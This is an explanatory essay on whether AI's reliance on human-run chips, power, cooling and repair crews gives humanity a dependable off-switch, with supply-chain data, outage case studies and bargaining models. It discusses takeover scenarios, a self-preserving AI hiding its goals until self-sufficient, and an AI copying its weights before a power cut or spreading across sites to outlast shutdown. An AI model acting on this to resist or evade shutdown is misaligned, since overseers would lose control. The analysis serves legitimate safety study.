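# Does AI's dependence on human-run supply chains give humanity a reliable off-switch?

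## The argument that AI cannot outlast its human suppliers

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on machines that need chips, electricity, cooling, network links and repairs, nearly all of which people supply. Some commentators conclude that humanity can always stop a dangerous AI by withholding what it needs. Others conclude that an AI capable of threatening its suppliers would realize that it could not run without them. On either view, dependence works as an off-switch. An off-switch is useful only if people can use it in time, will use it, and can withstand the consequences.

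The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. They need hardware both for training and for running the finished model, which is called inference. In training, developers run huge quantities of data through a large cluster of chips, often for months, and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights are stored in a file, which anyone who has it can copy. Running one copy of the model takes far less hardware than training it did. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) points out that the energy-hungry first phase of training need only happen once. A shortage of new chips therefore delays the next model but leaves the present one running, whereas a power cut at a data centre stops whatever is running there.

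### From the mine to the repair crew

Some inputs come from thousands of suppliers and some from only one. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated supply is at each step with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each supplier's market share, adds up the squares and multiplies the sum by 10,000. A single supplier scores 10,000, and four equal suppliers score 2,500. American competition authorities treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

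| Step | Who supplies it | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | 4,174 |
| Cloud computing | Three largest firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier models | Largest firm, 19% | about 1,150 |

The supply chain begins with minerals, where the bottleneck is usually refining. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, for example, but China refines 79% of it. Gallium has no ore of its own, so refiners recover it while processing aluminium ore. It makes up so little of a chip's cost that even a steep price rise barely changes the total, and Akimitsu infers that the danger lies in losing the supply altogether. Other countries can also build refineries, so this kind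 of chokepoint (an input that one or a few suppliers can withhold) lasts only until they do.

Chip factories, known as fabs, turn purified materials into circuits. Making a chip can take more than a thousand process steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Major suppliers include Shin-Etsu and SUMCO for silicon wafers, a few Japanese firms for light-sensitive coatings, and Linde, Air Liquide and Air Products for high-purity gases.

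Chip fabs need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 counts 5,100 suppliers. One of them, the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT, is the sole source of the lenses and mirrors, and ASML tells its investors that if Zeiss stopped production for long, "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". Machines already in use also need maintenance, and ASML describes engineers with the right expertise as scarce and typically not available from other industries.

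Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, then memory became the main bottleneck, with shortages likely to last through 2027. In 2025, four American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of both high-bandwidth memory and packaging, but only about 12% of advanced processor output. Much of the remaining processor output goes into phones and personal computers. A halt in high-bandwidth memory production would therefore hurt few besides AI developers, unlike a halt in advanced processor production, which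 would hurt almost everyone who buys electronics.

Finished chips go into data centres, which used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023. No single company dominates the grid. Akimitsu found that the connection queue limits it, with a new power plant typically waiting about five years. This delays new data centres but doesn't affect those already running, which depend on many separate utilities, network operators and repair crews in many countries.

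The chokepoints are therefore mostly in the supplies AI needs to expand and eventually replace its hardware, while the inputs for daily operation come from many suppliers.

### The case from self-destruction

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, published the best-known version of the dependence argument in an essay titled *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI). The essay replies to a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, in which everybody on Earth drops dead in the same second. Its premises are these:

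1. AI needs electricity from a grid that people run, and the grid is full of parts that break.
2. Chips wear out. The essay gives graphics processors, the main kind of AI chip, a life of about five to seven years.
3. Replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with a few key players at each step and the steps far apart.
4. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in engineers' heads and passes on through apprenticeship.
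5. An AI could not be confident of doing all this work itself until it had practised, and people would find the practice much easier to detect than a hidden intention.
6. An AI with long-term goals has to survive in order to pursue them.

An AI that killed everyone before securing its own supplies would therefore be betting its future on untested skills. The sixth premise is less weak than it looks. An AI without long-term goals might not mind dying, but it would also have less reason to kill, because the usual argument for expecting AI to seize power is that power helps with almost any long-term goal. AI Impacts concedes, however, that murder-suicide happens among humans and deserves some worry with AI too.

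The evidence for the fourth premise, which comes from the chip industry, is suggestive. *The Silicon Leash*, by the blogger dnhkng, compares TSMC with Samsung, which buys the same lithography machines and has a comparable research budget. By the blogger's figures for 2025, over 90% of TSMC's chips from one recent generation work, compared with about half of Samsung's. These figures are rough because chipmakers guard such numbers, but a gap that years of effort have not closed is what we would expect if the crucial knowledge were unwritten. However, the gap shows how slowly knowledge moves between two human organisations, and an AI that already had a fab's sensor data and maintenance records might learn faster.

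The fifth premise seems weaker because it assumes an AI would practise chipmaking in secret. If companies automate their own fabs, warehouses and power stations to save money, AI gains the same skills in full view, without giving anyone cause for alarm.

It is also odd to assume that an AI able to kill eight billion people in one second, which would take abilities far beyond any that exist, could not keep a power station going. A reader commenting below the essay similarly complains that the author never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial remedies. One remedy is to keep the suppliers alive. AI Impacts replies that an AI would have to persuade or enslave all the relevant people, all over the world, which is much harder than winning over a chosen few. That is true of open coercion, but suppliers who suspect nothing need no persuading because they already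 go to work for their wages.

Separate work supports the essay's conclusion. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND says a three-person team there tried to work out how an AI might cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or climate change. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the AI would have to keep hunting survivors after society had begun to collapse. The team therefore included the ability to operate without human support among four things the AI would need. The other three were the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical means, and enough persuasive power to get human help and stay hidden. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

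### A deterrent, a lever and a switch

If the essay is right, AI has a deterrent against killing everyone, because it would soon fail without them. Readers easily go further and conclude that people can withhold inputs AI needs (a lever) and that they would do so in time (a switch).

AI's dependence on human suppliers could deter it from killing them without giving people a reliable way to shut it down. For example, an AI whose hardware would certainly fail within six years of the last human's death could still help a small group take over a government in a month, while running in the data centres of a dozen companies that earn money from it. It would not need to kill its suppliers to do this, so the deterrent would not apply, and the fabs and repair crews would keep working as usual. People could cut the power, but nobody would if nobody understood what was happening until the month was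 over.

The deterrent and the off-switch depend on different facts. In the deterrent, every input vanishes at once without anyone having to decide anything, and it hardly matters whether the machines last a week or five years. An off-switch requires living people to choose to cut off particular inputs, against the wishes of whoever profits from them, and the cutoff has to take effect before the harm is done. An AI could also need people without obeying them, just as a company needs its electricity supplier but doesn't take orders from it.

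States have already restricted supplies that AI depends on. China put gallium exports under licence in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, as Akimitsu recounts, and Epoch AI describes how American export controls effectively closed the Chinese market to high-bandwidth memory. But in both cases a state acted against a rival while keeping its own AI industry supplied, so neither is an example of suppliers cutting off AI in general.

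Dependence on humans may even give an AI a motive for conflict. An AI intent on preserving itself would want to be certain that nobody could shut it off. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that such an AI might rationally try to end its dependence on humans altogether, hiding its goals while it was the weaker party. By this reasoning, the deterrent works only until AI becomes self-sufficient, and a self-preserving AI has strong reason to become self-sufficient as soon as it can.

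### Checkpoints along the way

A second argument is that AI has a long way to go before it could do without people. Richards and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence, an AI better than people at almost any cognitive task, will arrive. They argue that it would still need people until mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories, data-centre construction, cable-laying and the logistics connecting them could all run without human labour. Each big step towards such an economy would give people a chance to stop and reconsider. Until that economy exists, they write, humans are "as fundamental to AI’s existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours", and they expect humans and AI to develop a mutually useful relationship.

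People need plants to breathe and have still cleared a great deal of forest, so the comparison with plants is less comforting than its proponents intend. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a formal analysis, finds that AI's dependence on people can favour AI behaviour that benefits them, but only while people restore well-behaved systems in preference to others after failures and AI still needs people to do it.

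Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the checkpoints argument in explicit steps. A dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints: people decide to build it, give up control of its resources, automate the whole economy, let it near weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down. At any checkpoint people have the opportunity to intervene. Therefore people are able to prevent the catastrophe. For the last checkpoint the philosophers quote the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and suggested that people would then turn the computers off. (By 2023 Schmidt was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of misuse.)

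They reply that a superintelligence, once it exists, could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into secure networks, store copies of itself in many places, and embed itself so deeply in power grids and banks that shutting it down would do widespread damage. The first checkpoint, the decision whether to build one, is more promising than the later ones, but it requires people to recognise a dangerous system beforehand and agree not to build it. New abilities have often surprised developers, and when the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no frontier laboratory joined.

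Parts of this reply are weaker than they seem. An AI could not use trading profits to buy a second ASML, because none is for sale, and each hidden copy of a model would still need somewhere with working chips and power. Swoboda and colleagues also rely on the definition of superintelligence to assume that the system has whatever skill each step requires. Their points about damage, recognition and agreement do not depend on that assumption. A much weaker AI could also be damaging to remove or hard to recognise as dangerous, and laboratories' refusal to pause for six months shows that people can fail to use an opportunity to intervene.

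### What an off-switch has to do

Turning off a known model on known machines is simple, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call it a practical and effective safeguard in many settings. Shutdown becomes difficult once the danger has spread beyond those machines. They observe that the shutdown argument relies on people being able to identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a worse hazard. Applying these assumptions to a supply chain with many owners gives five tests.

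1. Somebody notices the danger. Testing can miss behaviour that appears only in real use, although automatic limits can sometimes act on a warning sign before anyone understands it.
2. Somebody has the authority to order the cut, and the people at the controls accept the order.
3. Enough suppliers act together. ASML alone could halt sales of its machines, but if the three largest cloud companies all pulled the plug, firms with 37% of the market would still be running, and a file of weights can move to them.
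4. The cut works before the harm is done. Losing power and losing the supply of new chips take effect on very different timescales, and stopping a system does not undo what it has already set in motion.
5. The cost is bearable. Sienicki and Sienicki describe organisations that keep both the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off, yet find it increasingly hard to do so because they have no workable substitute.

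An off-switch must pass all five tests at once. If it had an independent 80% chance of passing each, it would work about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice the tests are linked. Early notice gives a slow supply cutoff time to work, while a shutdown that threatens hospitals or banks will take longer to authorise and lose the cooperation of some suppliers it needs.

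## Engineering estimates: how long AI would run if each input stopped

If people cut off an input, AI keeps running until its reserve of that input runs out. Reserves include batteries, diesel tanks and chips already in service, so the delay ranges from minutes to decades. The table gives rough figures for a large AI data centre, and each row assumes that every other input keeps arriving. The figures for grid power, repairs and chips come from recorded events and failure logs. Those for fuel, cooling and fab supplies are estimates based on typical equipment and stocks, and some sites will differ widely from them.

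| Input that stops | Effect on AI | Who holds the input |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power | None while backup generators have fuel | One utility per site, thousands worldwide |
| Fuel for the generators, during a grid cut | Stops in half a day to three days | Many fuel distributors |
| Grid power and generators together | Stops within minutes, as batteries run down | The utility and the site's operator |
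| Cooling | Stops within minutes | The site's operator, sometimes a water utility |
| Outside network links | Outside users lose access at once, but the machines keep running | Several network companies per site |
| On-site staff and spare parts | Shrinks by half in about one to three years | Site operators and equipment makers |
| Replacement chips | Stops growing within months, shrinks by half in about seven years (plausible range 5 to 22) | TSMC, three memory makers and a few chip designers |
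| Supplies and servicing of fabs | Chip output falls within weeks or months, but installed chips keep working | ASML alone for the key machines, a handful of firms for many materials |

### When data centres left the grid

A data centre has two layers of protection against a power failure. An uninterruptible power supply, usually a bank of batteries, takes over as soon as the grid voltage becomes abnormal. The batteries last only long enough for a backup generator to start. Instead of batteries, some sites use a heavy flywheel, which generates power as it slows while a clutch connects a diesel engine.

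A grid fault on 10 July 2024 tested this equipment on a large scale in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, from NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes the event. At about seven in the evening, a lightning arrestor failed on a high-voltage line. Automatic switches at each end of the line tried three times to reconnect it, and every attempt hit the same fault. Over 82 seconds, the voltage in the surrounding area dipped six times to between 25% and 40% of normal, each time for less than a tenth of a second.

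Data centres then cut their demand on the grid by about 1,500 megawatts (MW), although the utility had not disconnected anybody. Many data centres have controls that count voltage dips and typically switch the site to backup power after three in a minute. The site stays on backup until somebody switches it back by hand. About 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reported that 60 data centres were involved.

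A similar event followed in February 2025, and then a much bigger one on 22 July 2026. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, traces the sequence for PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states. A cable pulled loose from its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let it overheat. Within half a minute, 2,970 MW of data-centre load had switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect about a minute later. Total demand across PJM's territory fell by almost 4%. PJM calls it the largest event of its kind in its history. PJM serves around 10,000 MW of large computing sites, so more than a third of that load disconnected in under two minutes. The sites' owners reconnected it within half an hour.

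The data centres were thus effectively without grid power, and they kept running. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, cite two such events as evidence that backup power could keep a dangerous system running after the authorities cut off its electricity. They rank six responses to an out-of-control AI, starting with monitoring, and put disconnection from the grid last because it is the most costly and least precise. The events are good evidence about short outages, but the sites had full fuel tanks, the longest episode lasted only hours, and many of the sites host ordinary websites and business software. We can therefore infer little from them about a cut that lasts a week.

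They do show a side effect of cutting power suddenly. When a large load vanishes, power stations briefly produce more than customers use, so frequency and voltage rise. In July 2026 the frequency reached 60.092 hertz instead of the normal 60, and PJM needed nine minutes to restore the balance by turning down generators. Dropping all 10,000 MW at once would cause a disturbance more than two and a half times as large. Operators could avoid most of that by disconnecting sites in stages, though that would take longer.

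Regulators are trying to stop data centres from disconnecting from the grid so readily. NERC and PJM each sent proposals to the federal energy regulator in November 2026 (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Under PJM's plan (PJM, 2026), computing sites of 50 MW or more would have to stay connected through brief disturbances. New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing sites would have a year to comply. This should make the grid more stable, but the sites would keep their generators, so a deliberate power cut would shut them down no faster than before.

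### Fuel, private power stations and orbit

Without the grid, a data centre can run its generators until the fuel stored on site runs out, and then it needs deliveries. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires enough fuel on site for 12 hours, and many operators keep enough for one to three days. A diesel generator yields about 4 kilowatt-hours per litre, so a site drawing 100 MW burns roughly 25,000 litres an hour, or 600,000 litres a day, which is about 18 large road tankers. A site ten times as big would need a tanker every eight minutes, and the data centres that left the grid in July 2026 would together have needed nearly 700 tankers a day.

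Fuel deliveries would therefore be easier to block than the large number of diesel sellers suggests, because few companies could keep up deliveries on that scale and police would easily spot the queue of lorries. But a fuel blockade would take a day or more to work. Some sites would stop sooner, because a data centre that only trains models can resume from a saved copy of its work after a power cut, and so has less reason to pay for full backup.

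Backup capacity is likely to grow with the industry. PJM forecasts up to 30,000 MW of additional large computing load by 2030, and if the new sites buy generators on the same scale as the old ones, the region will gain a second, privately owned power system. Some developers generate even their everyday power on site. In July 2025, health officials in Memphis, Tennessee, gave the AI company xAI a permit to run 15 gas turbines beside its data centre. Such a site may keep running through a grid cut, but it depends on its gas supplier instead. Gas usually arrives by pipeline and few sites store much of it, so cutting off the gas could stop the turbines sooner than blocking diesel deliveries would stop backup generators.

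Data centres in orbit would run on sunlight and shed their heat into space through radiators. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025. Google announced Project Suncatcher the same month, with two prototype satellites planned for early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX applied to American regulators to launch up to a million computing satellites. AI computing on the ground draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Orbital computing would have to grow enormously before it made much difference to an off-switch.

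If computing in orbit did grow, the electric utility, the fuel supplier and the water company could not stop an AI running there. The satellite's operator could still order a shutdown by radio, unless the AI had taken over the command link. A satellite also has no repair crew, so nobody would fix parts that failed.

### Cooling and network links

Losing cooling would stop AI sooner than losing any other input, except for a complete loss of electricity. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. If a rack of AI servers draws 120 kilowatts and has 100 kilograms of water in its cooling loop, the water would warm by about 0.3°C a second once it stopped shedding heat, or 30°C in under two minutes. The chips would slow down to prevent damage and then switch off. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that even the milder warmth of hot afternoons changed the speed of Meta's Llama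 3 training by 1–2%.

The pumps and fans belong to the site's operator, so outsiders have less control over them. NERC notes that they, too, are sensitive to voltage dips. A water utility can shut down a site that uses evaporative cooling, but only after any storage tanks run dry, while a site with sealed cooling loops uses very little water.

If the network were cut, users would lose access to the AI within seconds, and the AI would lose access to anything outside the building. Programs inside would keep running for as long as they had power. Colgan and colleagues doubt that the authorities could cut the network quickly, because they would have to reach internet carriers, exchange points and the building's operator, and a single missed connection could be enough for the AI to keep acting outside. The site's own staff could do it much more simply by unplugging the cables.

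Training is more vulnerable than inference to the loss of network links. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, mostly at Meta, 2026) says that a cluster of over 100,000 chips has to occupy several buildings. In conventional training all the chips work in step, so cutting the cables between the buildings would halt the run.

### Repair crews and spare parts

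Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions during a 54-day stretch of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips. Only three required significant work by engineers. Software handled the rest by restarting the job or moving it to a spare machine. But software cannot replace broken parts, so the data centre would eventually run out of spares if people stopped restocking them.

Failure logs give a rough idea of how fast an untended site would run down. In a later Meta run on about 32,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues recorded 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. If each interruption disabled a server for good, half the servers would be gone in ten months. That estimate is too pessimistic, because a server often works again after a restart. *Leto* (2026) cites two measurements of how often restarting the job on the same hardware was enough. It was enough for 22.7% of failures across 19 large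 training jobs at ByteDance, and for 73% in a study of a 256-chip cluster. If the same shares of Meta's interruptions needed only a restart, losing half the servers would take between 13 months and three years.

Combining figures from different companies in this way is crude, but IBM's failure rates give much the same range. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that 2–5% of IBM's hardware failed each month and that many of the failures needed repair by the manufacturer. Without repairs, half the hardware would have failed after 13 months at the higher rate and just under three years at the lower one.

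Losing the repair crews would therefore shrink AI's computing capacity several times faster than losing the supply of new chips. AI servers commonly hold eight chips, and a failed power supply or circuit board can put all eight out of use even though the chips still work. They would sit idle without a technician to move them to another machine.

Engineers are making AI less sensitive to partial losses for commercial reasons. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a 100,000-chip cluster suffers a failure every 18 minutes. (*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of about 30 minutes.) In conventional training, each failure stops every chip for up to ten minutes, which can leave only eight minutes in 18, or 44% of the time, for useful work. Meta's new method raises this to 80% by dividing the cluster into groups, so that a failure takes only one group offline. Such a cluster would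 also cope better if someone withheld power or parts from a fraction of it, so a supply cut would have to be more complete to work.

### How long the chips last

Suppose crews, power and cooling continue but no new chips arrive. If a fraction *f* of the working chips fails each year, the share left after *t* years is (1 − *f*)^*t*, and half remain after ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *f*) years.

The Llama 3 log supplies a value for *f*. It attributes 148 interruptions to faulty processors and 72 to the high-bandwidth memory packaged with them, a total of 220 in 54 days. The full cluster had 16,384 chips, so 1.34% of them failed in that time, or about 9% a year. Half would then be left after 7.3 years, and 39% after ten. (The percentage printed beside the 148 is too low for that count. If the percentage is right and the count wrong, the annual rate is closer to 8%.)

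That log covers early use of one type of chip, and more recent evidence is mixed. In the 32,000-chip run of Salpekar and colleagues, the same two causes account for 205 of 678 interruptions. With eight chips to a server, the rate is about 3% a year. The team credits earlier engineering work, but also the aggressive removal of malfunctioning chips, which would otherwise have added to the count. Another 122 interruptions came from faults in the devices on a server's internal connections, including some in the AI chips. Counting all 122 raises the rate to 5%.

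*From Detection to Recovery* covers a newer chip, Nvidia's B200, but its data come from a cluster of only 504 over 55 days. At a failure rate of 9% a year, one would expect about seven failures in that time, too few to judge the chip's reliability. *Leto* cites a worsening trend: the H100 had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as its predecessor, perhaps because it has more than twice as much memory.

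| Assumption | Lost per year | Half left after |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and memory faults, Llama 3 log | 9% | 7.3 years |
| The same faults, Salpekar and colleagues | 3% | about 22 years |
| The same plus internal connection faults | 5% | about 13 years |
| Every chip dies at exactly six years old | none, then all | about 5 years |

The rates in the first three rows may all be too high, because they count interruptions as permanent failures, and some of the chips counted as failed would have worked again after a reset. They may also be too low for later years, because they come from the first years of the chips' lives and assume that an old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one. Electronics wear out, so the later failure rates could be much higher.

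The last row takes wear to its extreme by assuming that every chip fails at six years, the middle of the five-to-seven-year lifetime that AI Impacts gives. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, so roughly half of all the capacity in existence is less than nine months old. That half would still be running more than five years after the last delivery, and then nearly all of it would fail within a few months. Under the 9% assumption, 57% of capacity would still be working after six years, and the decline would go on for decades.

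A dangerous model may need only a small part of the chip stock, so halving the stock would not halve the danger. If a site started with 100,000 chips and lost 9% a year, it would still have enough after 73 years to run one copy of a model that needs 100. Switches, cables and the building itself would fail long before then, but the example shows that attrition is a poor way to stop any one system.

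### What closing the fabs would do

A fab that lost its supplies would also keep running for a while on its stocks of chemicals and gases. Its lithography machines would run for a time without ASML's engineers, though with more and more faults. A silicon wafer takes about three months to pass through an advanced fab and then goes on to packaging and testing, so new chips would keep reaching data centres for several months after the last wafer entered production.

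After that, growth would end. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may be a lull between chip generations. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that continued for two more years, the world would have nearly seven times its present capacity. If deliveries stopped instead and 9% of chips failed each year, it would have 83% of its present capacity. Almost all of this eightfold gap would come from chips that were never made, and the rest from chips that failed.

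Chip failures normally have little effect on total computing power. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's older chip generations typically fall below half of the company's cumulative computing power about four years after their introduction, because the newer ones are so much more powerful and numerous. If the fabs closed, new chips would no longer make up for failures. But operators who now replace old chips when better ones arrive would keep them running until they broke, which would slow the decline.

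Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate from planned shipments of high-bandwidth memory that chips made over the next two years could run at least tens of millions of AI agents, and perhaps hundreds of millions, on the strongest models now available. If chip production stopped, most of those agents would never run. According to Stewart's (2026) summary of Epoch AI's research in *The Epoch Brief*, China is more exposed to disruption of the chip supply chain than the United States.

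### Fast and scattered, slow and concentrated

Cutting off power seems to be a faster way to stop AI than cutting off advanced chips, but power comes from many more sources. The estimates confirm the part about chips. A handful of companies could end the growth of AI within months, but the chips they had already sold would keep working for years.

Power fits the rule less well. Where a site has generators and fuel, cutting the grid alone takes a day or more to work, so the fast method is to cut both the grid and the generators. Power also isn't scattered for any one site, which usually has a single utility. In Virginia one company, Dominion, supplies two clusters of data centres with peak loads of 4,248 and 2,186 MW, according to Wharton's presentation. Computing is concentrated by country too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing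 capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

At a known site, the operator's staff control the generators, pumps and network cables, so they could stop everything inside within minutes without help from a utility or a chipmaker. An AI confined to one known site therefore depends on an input that is both fast and concentrated, but an AI that has spread to many sites does not. Colgan and colleagues observe that the sites able to run a model are more numerous, smaller and harder to see than those that could have trained it.

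Real shutdowns would also be messier than the table suggests, because it removes only one input at a time. A regional blackout would also stop water pumps, petrol stations and telephone networks, so data centres might fail sooner than their fuel stocks suggest. A slow shortage of chips would give operators time to adapt by stripping dead servers for parts, running the rest more gently and saving them for the most valuable work. Engineers also can't use failure logs to estimate how long people would take to order the cut.

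The order of the cuts also matters. The model in Meta's 32,000-chip run had 2 trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, they would take up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit network link could copy elsewhere in about 27 minutes. Diesel generators would keep the model running for at least 12 hours after the grid was cut. Cutting the grid first and leaving the network connected would therefore warn a system capable of copying itself and give it ample time to do so.

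## Theory: when being needed gives the power to stop

A supplier can have power over a customer without cutting it off, because the threat may be enough. This power is called leverage, the ability to change what another party does by withholding something it needs or making it worse off in some other way. Being needed does not guarantee leverage. Everyone in a town needs food, but a grocer who doubles prices loses customers to the shop next door.

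Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses game theory to work out when AI's need for people would keep people well off. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners. The paper tests the hope that humans and AI will need each other, so both will keep benefiting regardless of what the AI cares about.

### What an uncaring AI would concede

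Mohseni's model has two parties, humanity and AI, which divide one unit of resources such as land, energy and materials. The AI need not have wishes or feelings, as long as it acts as if it were pursuing goals. In the basic case it cares nothing for people and leaves them resources only when that serves its own goals. Three numbers then limit what it will concede:

- **θ (theta), the AI's independence:** the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human cooperation. At 0 it can do nothing alone, and at 1 it doesn't need people at all.
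- **x_h, the share people need:** the fraction of all resources that would leave them as well off as they were before AI. This share shrinks as AI makes resources more productive in human hands. In the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, a fourfold rise in productivity brings it down to 0.25.
- **γ (gamma), the cost people can impose:** the output the AI would lose to human retaliation if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its full output.

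Let the AI's full output be 1. If it cooperates with people and leaves them a share *x*, it produces 1 − *x*. If bargaining fails, it takes everything but produces only θ without human help, and retaliation cuts this to θ − γ. The AI therefore concedes *x* only if 1 − *x* is greater than θ − γ. Rearranging gives the condition under which it could leave people as well off as before:

x_h < 1 − θ + γ

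The term 1 − θ measures how much the AI depends on people, and γ measures how much they can hurt it. Suppose people need a share of 0.25 and the AI's independence, θ, is 0.9. The AI would get 0.75 by cooperating and 0.9 by going it alone. It would concede only 0.1 to keep people's help, so people must be able to inflict harm worth more than 0.15 to make cooperation its better option.

The AI's capability does not appear directly in the condition, because a more capable AI produces proportionally more both with people and without them. Capability still matters through γ, the damage people can do relative to the AI's output. In the example, a γ of 0.2 gives people total leverage of 0.3, which is enough. If the AI's output then grows tenfold and the damage stays the same, γ falls to 0.02 and total leverage to 0.12, less than half of what they need.

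Mohseni expects γ to shrink in this way, but whether it does depends on the kind of damage. A power cut stops everything running at a site, so the AI's loss grows with its output. Power cuts become less effective only if the AI gets better at avoiding them, for instance by spreading to more sites.

Meeting the condition makes a good deal for people possible but doesn't guarantee it. The outcome also depends on bargaining power, which includes how patient each side is and how quickly it can act, and on what people would lose if relations broke down. Mohseni calls that loss δ (delta) and measures it as a fraction of what people had before AI. If δ is one half, an AI with overwhelming bargaining power needs to offer people little more than half of what they had, unless they need more than that to keep working. This is true even if the AI could produce nothing without them.

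Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of the model's parameters. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62.3% of them, but bargaining with an uncaring AI produced one in only 36.8%. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities. In one scenario where AI steadily gains the advantage, people fall below their old standard of living when AI's independence is about 0.34, although an acceptable deal remains possible until it reaches 0.67. People can therefore end up worse off while AI still depends heavily on them.

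### Why interchangeable suppliers have no leverage

So far we have treated humanity as a single bargaining party. Suppose instead that two identical groups can each supply an input the AI cannot do without. Each group needs 10 units of income to be as well off as before, but would be left with 3 if it sold nothing. If one asks for 10, the other can ask for 9 and win the sale. The first can then ask for 8, and so on down to 3, even if the input is worth 1,000 to the AI. Competition between AIs for human help tends to raise the human share, but cannot raise it above 1 − θ, the value of that help.

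Suppliers can escape the price war by acting together, and a sole supplier has no rival. Only those who control a chokepoint therefore have leverage. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls what AI depends on. This elite stays above its old standard of living until the AI's independence passes 0.92, even if the AI cares about nobody. For the other 95% to stay above theirs, the AI must care a great deal about them even when its independence is only 0.5. Much of this gap comes from assuming that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If Mohseni gives the majority the elite's figures, they too are safe at 0.5 with an uncaring AI.

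A sole supplier such as ASML could use its position to demand higher prices or special treatment. Its shareholders might well prefer that to shutting AI down.

Price wars matter less if suppliers want to stop AI, because they can refuse to sell at any price. The outcome then depends on how many of them have to refuse. Suppose each of five suppliers independently has a 50% chance of refusing. If AI needs all five, one refusal stops the supply, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. If any one supplier is enough, all five have to refuse, and the chance of that is 0.5⁵, or 3%. The table gives the chance that supply stops in these and other cases.

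| AI needs | Each refuses with probability 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five suppliers | 41% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Any three of them | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| Any one of them | 0.001% | 3% | 59% |

New chips come from a chain of suppliers, most of which are indispensable. In a simplified chain, ASML and the chipmaker TSMC are each indispensable, while any one of three makers of high-bandwidth memory could keep some supply going. If each of the five companies independently has a one-half probability of refusing, the chain has a 78% chance of breaking. Even then, the chips already in data centres would keep working for years.

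Power is closer to the "any one" case. If a data centre has one electric utility and five fuel companies, any of which could keep its generators running, all six have to refuse to supply it before it loses power. The chance of that is under 2%. Similarly, an AI with copies at five sites, each under a different operator, keeps running unless all five operators switch it off. If the AI is confined to one site, that site's operator can stop it alone.

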